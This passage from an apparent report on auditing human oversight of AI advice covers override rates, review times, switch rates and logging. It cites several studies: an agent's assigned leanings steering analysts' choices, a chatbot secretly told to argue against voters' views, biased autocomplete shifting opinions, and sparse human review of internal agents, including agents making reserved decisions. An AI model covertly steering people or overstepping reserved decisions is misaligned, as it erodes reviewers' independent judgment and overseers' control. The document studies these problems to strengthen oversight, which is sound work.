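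A randomised trial at the AI developer Anthropic suggests how much the early stages of a decision can matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as writing code and running calculations. The analysts had to make four technical choices and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. For instance, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and count every farm in the cooperative or only those enrolled (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, but the analysts did not know the agent's preferences were random.

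The analysts followed the agent on 86% of the technical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the technical choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An assessor who looked only at the final step might have wrongly concluded that the analysts were deciding for themselves.

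The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group, so it needs to be replicated. The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side, and the analysts were new to farming. However, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents evidently have leanings too, even if they argue for them less forcefully.

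### Direction and authorization at AI companies

AI developers now use their own agents for much of their research and publish some figures about it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues use these figures to ask how much of the work people still control. They wrote the paper for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

The paper divides decision-making into two functions. "Direction-setting" means deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. "Authorization" means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. In the table above, direction-setting belongs mostly to the first two stages and authorization to the fifth.

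According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still set the broad direction, and senior staff still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge research ideas, cites a similar finding by the evaluation group METR, which examined four leading developers and saw no sign that they were leaving their research priorities or budgets to agents.

The agents' role below that level is growing quickly. Anthropic classified 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 as led by its model Claude, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means the AI completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer from this figure that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. That goes too far, because the figure describes who carries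 out tasks, and the body of the paper attributes deployment decisions to humans.

The paper also estimates that people review less than 0.01% of the activity of internal agents. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, people review between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding sessions. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most 0.0001% of all transcripts.

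These are counts of dedicated safety reviews, and the Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform. They would leave out an engineer's checks of an agent's code during ordinary work. Most of the activity is also routine, so a tiny percentage does not by itself show that people have lost control of important decisions. The share of consequential steps that a person examined would be more useful, but the published figures do not include it.

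For decisions that a company reserves for people, Pistillo and colleagues propose that it disclose:

- a list of those decisions;
- the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that the human approvers reject;
- every instance in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway.

Other organisations could adopt the same measures, starting with the list of decisions reserved for humans. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether an agent that made a decision exceeded its role. Pistillo and colleagues note that it remains unclear which decisions the AI companies have committed to reserving for humans. Anthropic, for example, is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

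All three measures concern authorization. Approvers might reject every flawed proposal they receive and still choose only among projects that agents thought of. The paper therefore proposes separate measures of who sets direction, including how autonomously agents perform each type of task and how much computing power they may use on experiments without asking permission. An equivalent measure for the manufacturer's purchasing system would be how many suppliers it may rule out without anyone looking at them.

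### How far hidden steering moves opinion

An AI adviser might also influence people by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters in three American states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot for everyday tasks. For the next eight weeks, some had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

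The researchers treated a basic income of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a more sensitive measure based on three questions detected a small shift, about a tenth the size of the one from the open conversation.

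One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the subject. Even among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that from the open conversation. The covert remarks were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212.

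The experiment may overstate what covert steering can do, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views, paid participants to use the chatbot and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. It may also understate what steering can do, because they kept the chatbot's instructions restrained, did not train the model to be more persuasive, and told participants that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. They measured the 21-point shift straight after the conversation, so the experiment does not show how long it lasted.

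The experiment's main limitation for an assessor is that it concerned political opinions. An AI adviser at work comments on the specific case the reviewer is considering, and the reviewer may not have formed a view yet. This may help explain why the analysts in the Anthropic trial followed their agent so often. An adviser can also determine a result by leaving out an option, without changing anybody's opinion.

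Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can detect it by auditing its responses. That is a good reason to keep the exact advice that reviewers saw. Omissions are harder to detect because the advice may contain no trace of them. To find them, an organisation must also keep a record of what the system considered and discarded.

### Choosing the cases

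The assessor should sample from every case that entered the process, including those that no person saw. Suppose 1,300 people applied to the lender during the quarter in which its committee received 1,000 recommendations. Software rejected 220 at an initial check, and another 80 gave up after reading on the website that they were unlikely to qualify. A sample from the committee's minutes would miss all 300. The assessor can find such gaps by comparing the number of applications with the number of recorded outcomes. Pistillo and colleagues similarly want AI companies to separately report warnings that agents resolve without human review.

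The assessor should sample routine and consequential cases separately. If 40 of the committee's 1,000 cases are large loans, a random sample of 50 will contain two large loans on average and none about one time in eight. A better sample would be all 40 large loans and a random 60 of the other 960. The assessor should report the two groups separately, or weight them by their true numbers before combining them. Another reason to avoid a single average, given by Pistillo and colleagues, is that people may be slightly involved in most of a company's research while agents run one whole line of it.

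Reviewers should define "consequential" before looking at the results, based on how much harm a mistake could do, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could reverse it. They should not rely on the AI system's own risk rating, because if the system wrongly marked a dangerous case as routine, the case would also miss the closer examination.

The assessor should also separate approvals from refusals, for the reasons that emerged in the SCHUFA case and the ICO's recruitment work. Cases should be sorted first by the system's recommendation and then by the final decision. Suppose the system recommended granting 700 loans and refusing 300, and the committee made 20 changes, all from grant to refusal. The committee made the lender more cautious, but it accepted all 300 refusals the system recommended.

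The sample should cover busy and quiet weeks, and the periods before and after each software update. Assessors should collect past cases before announcing the assessment, since reviewers may take more care once they know about it. Even a sample with no problems leaves some doubt. If reviewers had left 5% of the routine cases unexamined, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

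### What to log

Past records will often be too thin, so the organisation may have to start keeping better ones. Six items allow an assessor to reconstruct most decisions:

| Item | What to save | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | The reviewer's view before the advice appears, with "undecided" as a possible answer | The reviewer may already have read an AI-written summary |
| Advice shown | The exact text or score, the software version, the order of the options and any the system discarded | Running the case again later may produce different advice |
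| Time | When the reviewer opened the case, saw the advice and decided | An open file does not show that anyone was reading it |
| Information opened | Which documents the reviewer opened, and when | People can open a document without reading it, or read a paper copy |
| Reasons | The reviewer's own words, any AI draft and the edits made to it | A fluent draft can make a brief review look thorough |
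| Final decision | The outcome, who chose it and when it took effect | The system may have acted before the recorded approval |

The order of these entries matters because a form that asks for the reviewer's own view after the agent has stated its preference will partly record the agent's view. In 77% of decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick.

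Reviewers also need a way to record that they have no view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which merely being able to consult an AI tool nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment. If the lender's form offers only "grant" and "refuse", an undecided reviewer has to guess. If the system then advises the opposite and the reviewer follows it, the log will wrongly show that the reviewer changed their mind.

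Asking for an unaided judgment can improve a review, because people may read a file more carefully if they have to commit to an answer first. The log would then describe a better process than the usual one. To limit this, the lender could ask for unaided judgments on a random fifth of cases and check whether the final decisions in those cases differ from those in the rest.

Written reasons need the most caution. When the analysts in the Anthropic trial explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Most of them accurately remembered what they had chosen, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They need not have been lying, because people can adopt an argument and forget where it came from, or think that only its merits matter.

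The record becomes still less reliable if the AI drafts the reasons. An approver may sign a polished explanation that describes the system's case for the recommendation rather than their own thinking. The software in *Holland* similarly produced minutes of directors' meetings. Drafting help can also change what the writer believes. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people in which biased writing suggestions shifted their views on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking without their noticing. One of the researchers told Scientific American that warning participants before or after did not prevent the shift.

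Reviewers should write a sentence or two of their own before they see an AI draft. Asking them for the strongest fact against their decision helps, because that is hard to supply without looking at the file. KIberblick also recommends recording which alternatives the agent suggested and which ones people checked for themselves. If a reviewer uses an AI draft, the software should automatically save both the draft and the final text in a log that neither the reviewer nor the AI system can edit.

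## Reading agreement rates, override rates and review times

If an organisation keeps a log, an assessor can quickly calculate three figures covering every case. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation. The override rate is the share in which the human departs from it. Review time is the time between the reviewer opening a case and deciding it. These figures measure how a review ended or how long it lasted, so they are only proxies for whether the reviewer's judgment affected the outcome.

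If the only options are to grant or refuse, the agreement and override rates add up to 100%, so they are one measurement. With more options, someone has to decide what counts as an override. The lender's committee might approve half the sum requested, or send a file back for a missing payslip and then accept the system's revised recommendation. Comparing only the last recommendation with the final decision would count the second case as agreement, even though the committee changed the result.

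Some organisations cannot count overrides. To recognise one, they must link a later human action to an earlier AI output, and working systems often fail to record that link, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI. The paper also reports that no general statistics exist on how far people trust or check AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings, and that most experiments use artificial tasks. The best-documented field cases are therefore several years old and involve much simpler software than today's AI advisers.

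### Two reviewers who each override 3%

Suppose Anna and Ben each receive 1,000 recommendations and each override 30. Without the AI, Anna would have reached the same answer in 970 cases, and she overrides the 30 recommendations she disagrees with. Ben would have reached the same answer in only 700 cases. He overrides 30 of the 300 recommendations he disagrees with and gives up his own view on the other 270.

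| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed unaided | 970 | 700 |
| Would have disagreed unaided | 30 | 300 |
| Kept own view and overrode the AI | 30 | 30 |
| Gave up own view | 0 | 270 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

Let *d* be the share of cases in which a reviewer's unaided judgment differs from the advice, and *k* the share of those cases in which the reviewer keeps that judgment. If reviewers never reject advice that they would have agreed with unaided, the override rate is *d* × *k*. This rate is 3% for both Anna (0.03 × 1) and Ben (0.3 × 0.1). A log of recommendations and final decisions shows the override rate, but not *d* or *k* separately. Collecting more cases does not help, because the two reviewers would still have the same rate after 100,000 recommendations.

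To separate them, the assessor needs to know what each reviewer thought before seeing the advice, which the switch rate also requires. Ordinary records seldom contain this. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research noting that many real decision processes include no independent human decision before the AI becomes involved. The research literature has a similar gap. *Assessing appropriate reliance* (Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues) reviews the available metrics, finds that most measure agreement between people and AI, and proposes measuring the AI's influence instead.

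Deferring to a more accurate system may have improved Ben's results, so he is not necessarily the worse reviewer. Anna's figures don't prove that she is careful either, since she and the system may miss the same problems.

### What an override rate can establish

Schoeffer and colleagues separate overrides of wrong advice from overrides of correct advice. In their example, a system gets seven of ten cases right and a person overrides three of its recommendations. All ten final decisions are correct if those three recommendations were wrong, but only four are correct if they were right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

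An override rate is more useful if the assessor also knows how often the system is wrong. In the lender's test on past applications, the system made 80 mistakes in 1,000. At the same error rate, a committee that overrides 20 of 1,000 new recommendations can correct at most 20 mistakes, leaving at least 60. Its review would then be missing most of the system's errors, but the members may still have read the files, since some errors may not be detectable from them.

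If the committee's override rate falls from 8% to 2% over a year, the system may have improved, or the members may have stopped checking. The outcomes of the approved loans would help to tell which. A steady rate can also be a warning sign. If an update makes the system misread many self-employed applicants' incomes and the committee overrides no more often than before, its members are probably not checking incomes.

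Rates measured over a short period may not reflect a settled habit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back toward their earlier practice. Small samples can also mislead, because a reviewer who overrides 3% of recommendations in the long run has about a one in five chance of overriding none of the next 50.

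### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres had to use a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three "assistance profiles". In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a questionnaire of 24 questions, each worth up to eight points. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 in the third, which in practice excluded them from most employment programmes. The researchers estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

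A counsellor could change the profile. In later research, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reported that staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. But staff had to justify their choice only if it differed from the software's, and HIIG, a Berlin research institute, noted in 2018 that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

The correction rate also understated the counsellors' influence, because they sometimes chose which answers to enter to obtain a particular profile. For example, a person who said the job centre should find them work received seven points, while someone who expected to find work with the centre's support received none. An applicant whose total of 62 included those seven points belonged in the third profile. If the counsellor entered the zero-point answer, the total fell to 55 and the applicant moved to the second profile. The records would show that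 the counsellor had agreed with the software.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on why staff over-rely on such systems has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. Its study of the Polish tool identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as other influences on oversight. Training counsellors to resist automation bias would do little good if they were agreeing with the tool because disagreeing took more work.

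### Spain's VioGén risk tool

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers complete a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk score that affects how much protection she receives. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers leave the score unchanged 95% of the time and concludes that they are delegating their judgment to the system.

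The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The 95% comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and Eticas introduces it without saying how many assessments it covers. Eticas also restates it as 95% of officers choosing not to alter the score, which is a different claim. If 100 officers each made 20 assessments and each changed one, 95% of the scores would stand even though every officer had changed one. Officers like Anna and officers like Ben could both produce this figure, so we can't tell from it whether they delegated their judgment or agreed with the system.

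According to an account of the system in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. Together, the two figures imply that officers almost never lower it. An assessor should therefore count changes in each direction separately and ask whether reviewers are allowed to make both. Even if they are, officers may be reluctant to lower a score because they could be blamed if the woman is later attacked.

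A workload effect would be stronger evidence of deference than the 5%. A woman's danger does not decrease because the police are busy, so a drop in overrides during busy periods suggests that something other than the facts of the case is affecting the decisions. Eticas is cautious about this effect and attributes the idea to another researcher. An organisation can check for it in its own logs by comparing override rates in busy and quiet weeks with a similar mix of cases.

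Outsiders could not settle the matter, because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (August 2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm.

### Friction and token overrides

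The Polish rule is an example of asymmetric friction, where departing from the advice takes more effort or carries more risk than following it. Reviewers who follow bad advice can at least blame the system. The EDPS points out that operators may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, and making sure that reviewers' careers don't suffer when overrides slow the work down. Written reasons for every agreement would soon become boilerplate, particularly if an AI drafts them. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases would be less of a burden, but reviewers should learn which cases are in the sample only after they decide.

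An organisation can also test whether the effort of overriding deters its reviewers. For one month, the lender could stop requiring written justifications for overrides from half of its reviewers, chosen at random. If they override 9% of recommendations while the others still override 3%, the requirement was probably suppressing a good deal of disagreement. Some of the extra overrides may be careless, so someone should read that group's overrides before the lender abolishes the requirement.

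A high override rate can be equally artificial. If managers announce that reviewers should override at least 3% of recommendations, reviewers can meet the target with changes that hardly matter. Suppose a loan officer records 30 overrides in 1,000 cases, but 26 of them only move the first repayment date by a few days. The other four change whether the loan is granted, so her override rate on that decision is 0.4%.

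The EU guidelines that rule out token reviews also warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement", in a passage quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation by the Dutch data protection authority. To find token overrides, an assessor can check:

- how much each override changed for the person affected;
- whether the stated reason mentions a fact that was missing from the AI's summary;
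- whether overrides bunch together just before a reporting deadline;
- whether a manager later reversed them.

### How long a review should take

Review times are most useful when compared with the minimum time a meaningful check would take. To estimate that minimum, the assessor first identifies the documents a reviewer would have to read to notice the system's most common mistakes, then times a few experienced people reading them without the advice. At the lender, a full review takes 40 minutes, but comparing the summary with the payslips and a bank statement might take six. If a committee member approves 200 applications at 45 seconds each, she cannot have checked the incomes during that session.

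A longer time is much weaker evidence, since a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else. Averages can also hide how reviewers divide their time between cases. Suppose Anna and Ben both average ten minutes a case. Anna spends four minutes on each simple case, which make up three-quarters of her work, and 28 minutes on each hard one. Ben spends ten minutes on every case. Anna's pattern suggests that she responds to what is in the file, while Ben may be following a routine. Someone who has seen neither the advice nor the review times should decide which cases are hard.

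Even Anna's pattern could have another cause, because the AI may write longer explanations for hard cases and she may be reading only the explanations. The assessor should therefore compare her times with the documents she opened. The assessor should also separate the times by recommendation, because an average could hide the pattern the ICO found in recruitment, where managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates.

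Some reviewers prepare outside the system. A committee member may read printed files the evening before, then approve ten in a minute. Calendars, print records and dated notes can support her claim that she read them, and she should be able to discuss details that do not appear in the AI's summary. Preparation counts as review of a case only if it concerned that case, because a reviewer who knows the lending policy thoroughly still cannot tell from it that a particular applicant's payslip is forged.

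Employers can also set review-time targets that are too short. PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, reposted a report that the health insurer Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance. Some of its doctors reportedly complained that they could not do the job well in that time. If an assessor finds that most reviews finish just under such a target, the target may be determining how carefully people read.

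### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure for review time also comes from Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two do not match Cigna's list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

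Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds. The 1.2 seconds is therefore probably an average over batches, and does not show that anyone looked at each claim for even that long. ProPublica also could not establish how many of the claims the system processed were paid and how many went to doctors for denial. Without knowing how often doctors refused to deny a claim, nobody can calculate an override rate.

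Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit by patients set out their positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies developed beforehand from scientific literature. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

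The label matters little here, because an assessor would ask the same questions about a simple list. The argument about preparation matters more, because a doctor who knows the policy well might need only a few seconds to confirm that a diagnosis is not on the list. But 1.2 seconds is hardly enough even for the checks Cigna describes, so if the figure is right, the doctors can't have done them separately for each claim. They might have confirmed once that the rule applied to a whole batch. In that case, a human would have made a decision about the rule, and the software would then have decided which patients it covered.

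A patient's own circumstances might matter to a decision, and spending more time on it does not guarantee that the reviewer gets it right. In one of the denied claims, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An independent doctor later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Journalists chose this case, so it can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happened. Nor can the number of appeals, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences.

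On 31 March 2025 the federal judge Dale Drozd dismissed several claims in the lawsuit but allowed part of it to continue. He was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case. The health plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), and Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could do so "as long as a medical director pushes the button". In August 2026 the parties were still questioning witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed extending arguments over whether the case could proceed as a class action until March 2027. The 1.2-second figure therefore remains reported and disputed.

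### Which figures justify further testing

A 97% agreement rate is a weak reason to suspect a particular reviewer, because Anna and Ben both have one. It may still justify a test if mistakes would be serious. The patterns below are better reasons for suspicion, because careful review would not normally produce them.

| Pattern | Why it justifies a test | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
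| Reviewers override less often than the system makes mistakes | Some mistakes must be getting through | The files contain no sign of those mistakes |
| The override rate stays level after the advice gets worse | Reviewers have probably not noticed | The change affected very few cases |
| Overrides fall in busy weeks | Workload may be affecting decisions | Different kinds of case arrive in those weeks |
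| Most reviews are shorter than the least time needed to read the file | Reviewers did not read it in the system | They read it elsewhere |
| Easy and hard cases take equally long | Reviewers may be following a routine | Paperwork takes up most of the time |
| Overrides rise when disagreeing becomes easier | Friction was suppressing disagreement | Reviewers are making more careless changes |

The first and fourth patterns are the most useful because they rest on arithmetic and leave fewer innocent explanations. Combining patterns can rule out some of the remaining explanations. For example, if committee members read loan files at home, that would explain why they approve loans in 20 seconds, but not why they failed to react when the AI misread hundreds of incomes after an update.

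Agreement rates, override rates and review times can show that a review was too short or missed too many errors, but even together they would not reveal the 270 views that Ben gave up.

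## Testing whether the AI's advice changes the human's decision

To find the views that Ben gave up, an organisation has to learn what its reviewers would decide without the AI's advice. Four tests can help, and each answers a different question.

| Test | What it identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a first judgment, then show the advice | How often reviewers give up their own view | Recording takes time and may change how people decide |
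| Withhold or vary the advice at random | How far the advice shifts decisions on average | Some cases go without advice that might have helped |
| Replay old cases with seeded errors | Whether reviewers reject bad advice | Preparing realistic cases takes work |
| Remove the AI for a period | Whether people can still decide without it | Work slows down and decisions may get worse |

### Recording a first judgment

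The reviewer opens the file with the advice hidden and enters a decision, which may be "undecided". The software locks this entry and displays the advice, and the reviewer then enters a final decision. The software should also hide any AI-written summary until the reviewer has entered the first decision, so that the AI does not influence it.

The assessor then looks at the cases in which the reviewer initially disagreed with the AI:

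switch rate = cases in which the reviewer then adopted the advice ÷ cases in which the first judgment differed from the advice

For example, a loan officer judges 200 cases before seeing the AI's recommendations, and she and the AI disagree on 40. After seeing the advice, she adopts the AI's answer in 30 of those cases and keeps her own in ten. Her switch rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, although her final agreement rate is 95%. Cases where she was undecided should be counted separately, because she had no answer to switch from but the advice may have decided them.

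If the decision is an amount, the assessor can measure how far the reviewer moved:

weight of advice = (final decision − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

Suppose the officer would lend £10,000, the system recommends £20,000, and she settles on £16,000. She has moved £6,000 across the £10,000 gap between her first figure and the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Some papers use absolute differences in this formula, which hides the direction of the change. If she had instead cut the loan to £4,000, the weight would also come out as 0.6, when it should be −0.6. The formula doesn't work if the first judgment equals the advice, and it gives erratic results if the two are very close.

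Neither measure shows whether the changes were improvements. In the lender's test on past applications, the committee and the system disagreed on 150 cases, and the system was right about 110 of them. A discerning committee might switch in 100 of those 110 cases and in 10 of the 40 that the system got wrong, leaving it with 130 correct decisions. A less discerning one might switch in 80 of the 110 and 30 of the 40, leaving it with only 90, fewer than if it had followed the system every time. Both have a switch rate of 73%. The assessor should therefore calculate the rate separately for good and bad advice whenever the right answer is known. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a measure of automation bias that counts only cases in which people abandon a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice.

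Medical studies show that similar agreement rates can hide large differences in how often an AI changes people's decisions. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four experiments with just over 300 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians diagnosed past cases, saw a simulated AI system's diagnosis and then decided again. In their final decisions, twelve radiologists examining knee scans agreed with the AI 71% of the time, and seven orthopaedists examining spinal X-rays did so 72% of the time. But the radiologists changed their diagnosis to match the AI's in only 3% of all cases, compared with 19% for the orthopaedists. These figures imply switch rates of roughly 10% and 45%, though the orthopaedists made only 84 decisions in total.

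Published rates are easy to misread because researchers use different names for them. Campagner and colleagues call the measure defined above the "switch fraction" and use "switch rate" for changes as a share of all recommendations.

### How a first judgment can change the final one

Besides encouraging closer reading, recording a first judgment may change how people respond to advice. Some reviewers may defend their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the switch rate too low. The rate would be too high if reviewers answer carelessly at first because they know they can change their answer later.

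The radiologists' results are consistent with a tendency to defend first answers. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own diagnosis several times as often as they gave it up. But they had little reason to defer, since the AI was right 80% of the time and they were right 79% of the time on their own. All of them recorded a first diagnosis, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved if they had not.

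Suppose an organisation has reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice in a random fifth of cases. If their final decisions match the advice 90% of the time in those cases but 97% of the time in the rest, recording a first judgment has probably made them more independent. The rate at which they switch to the AI's answer would then understate how much they defer in normal work.

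People also change their minds without any advice, so the software can sometimes ask for a second decision without showing a recommendation. If reviewers change 4% of their answers in these cases, the assessor should not attribute a 4% rate of change to the AI when reviewers do see a recommendation.

### Withholding or varying the advice

A randomised test can show whether advice changes decisions without anyone recording a first judgment. The system produces a recommendation for every case, but the software hides a random selection of them. The assessor then compares how often decisions match the hidden recommendations with how often they match the displayed ones.

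Reviewers like Ben would match 70% of hidden recommendations and 97% of displayed ones. The advice therefore raises agreement by 27 percentage points, out of a possible 30. If seeing the advice never makes reviewers reject an answer they would have given anyway, their switch rate is 27 ÷ 30, or 90%. Reviewers like Anna would match 97% of both hidden and displayed recommendations. The test gives an average across many cases and cannot show which decisions the advice changed.

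An early test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at hearings where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw its output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Decisions matched the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time when the judge did not see it and 75.5% when the judge did. The difference of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0) is unlikely to be due to chance.

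The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendations. Some of the tool's effects cancelled out, so an assessor who compared only these totals would have concluded that it made no difference. An earlier paper on the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect but some evidence that the tool made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

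Limited deference was reasonable in this court. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that following them automatically would have produced worse ones.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a newer field experiment from Harvard and its partners, found a larger effect. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real entries in a competition for health projects. The screeners included 72 experts connected with the organiser, MIT Solve, and most of the others were students. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or a recommendation from GPT-4 with written reasons. Their decisions matched the AI's 54% of the time when they did not see its recommendation, 73% when they saw it, and 75% when they also saw the reasons.

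The reasons mattered most when the AI recommended rejecting an entry on a matter of opinion. Without advice, 24% of decisions agreed with these rejections. The recommendation alone raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, and the recommendation with reasons raised it by about 32. Experts and non-experts responded similarly overall.

The group without recommendations could still open an AI-written summary of each entry, so the experiment measured the effect of the recommendation but not of everything the AI contributed. An organisation that hides only the final recommendation will have the same gap in its results.

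Accounts of the study differ on whether advice given with reasons improved decisions. The abstract of a later paper by Lane and colleagues reports that both groups with AI advice outperformed people working alone, and that adding reasons did not improve decisions further. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. There, the reasons led people to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. In all versions, reasons increased compliance without making decisions better than the bare recommendation did. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate experiment, in which AI-written explanations somewhat increased reliance but did not substantially change accuracy.

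Organisations can learn a lot by giving everyone the AI's recommendation but randomly showing or hiding its reasons. Changing the recommendation is riskier. In the Anthropic trial with farming data, a coin flip could determine the recommendation because both options were defensible and the cooperative was fictional. A lender handling real applications shouldn't reverse a sound recommendation just to see whether the human's decision changes.

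Researchers can vary advice more freely in simulations. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a hiring exercise covering 16 jobs. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favored one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the AI's advice was poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 points in some conditions. Asking reviewers whether they trust the system therefore can't replace testing whether its advice changes their choices.

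The main objection to withholding advice is that it may make some decisions worse. The organisation should never withhold urgent safety warnings, and it should end the experiment if decisions made without advice turn out badly. Reviewers may also work harder when they notice that the advice is missing, in which case the test measures their best effort rather than their usual work.

Detecting small effects requires many cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 90%, the lender needs about 60 cases in each group. To detect a rise from 70% to 75%, similar to the one in Wisconsin, it needs about 1,250 in each group. If a few reviewers handle most of the cases, it needs more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

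### Replaying old cases with seeded errors

Withholding advice shows whether people follow it, but they may follow it because it is good. A seeded-error test checks what they do when it is bad:

1. Choose closed cases in which later events or independent experts have established the right answer.
2. Restore each file to its state on the day of the decision, and remove the original result.
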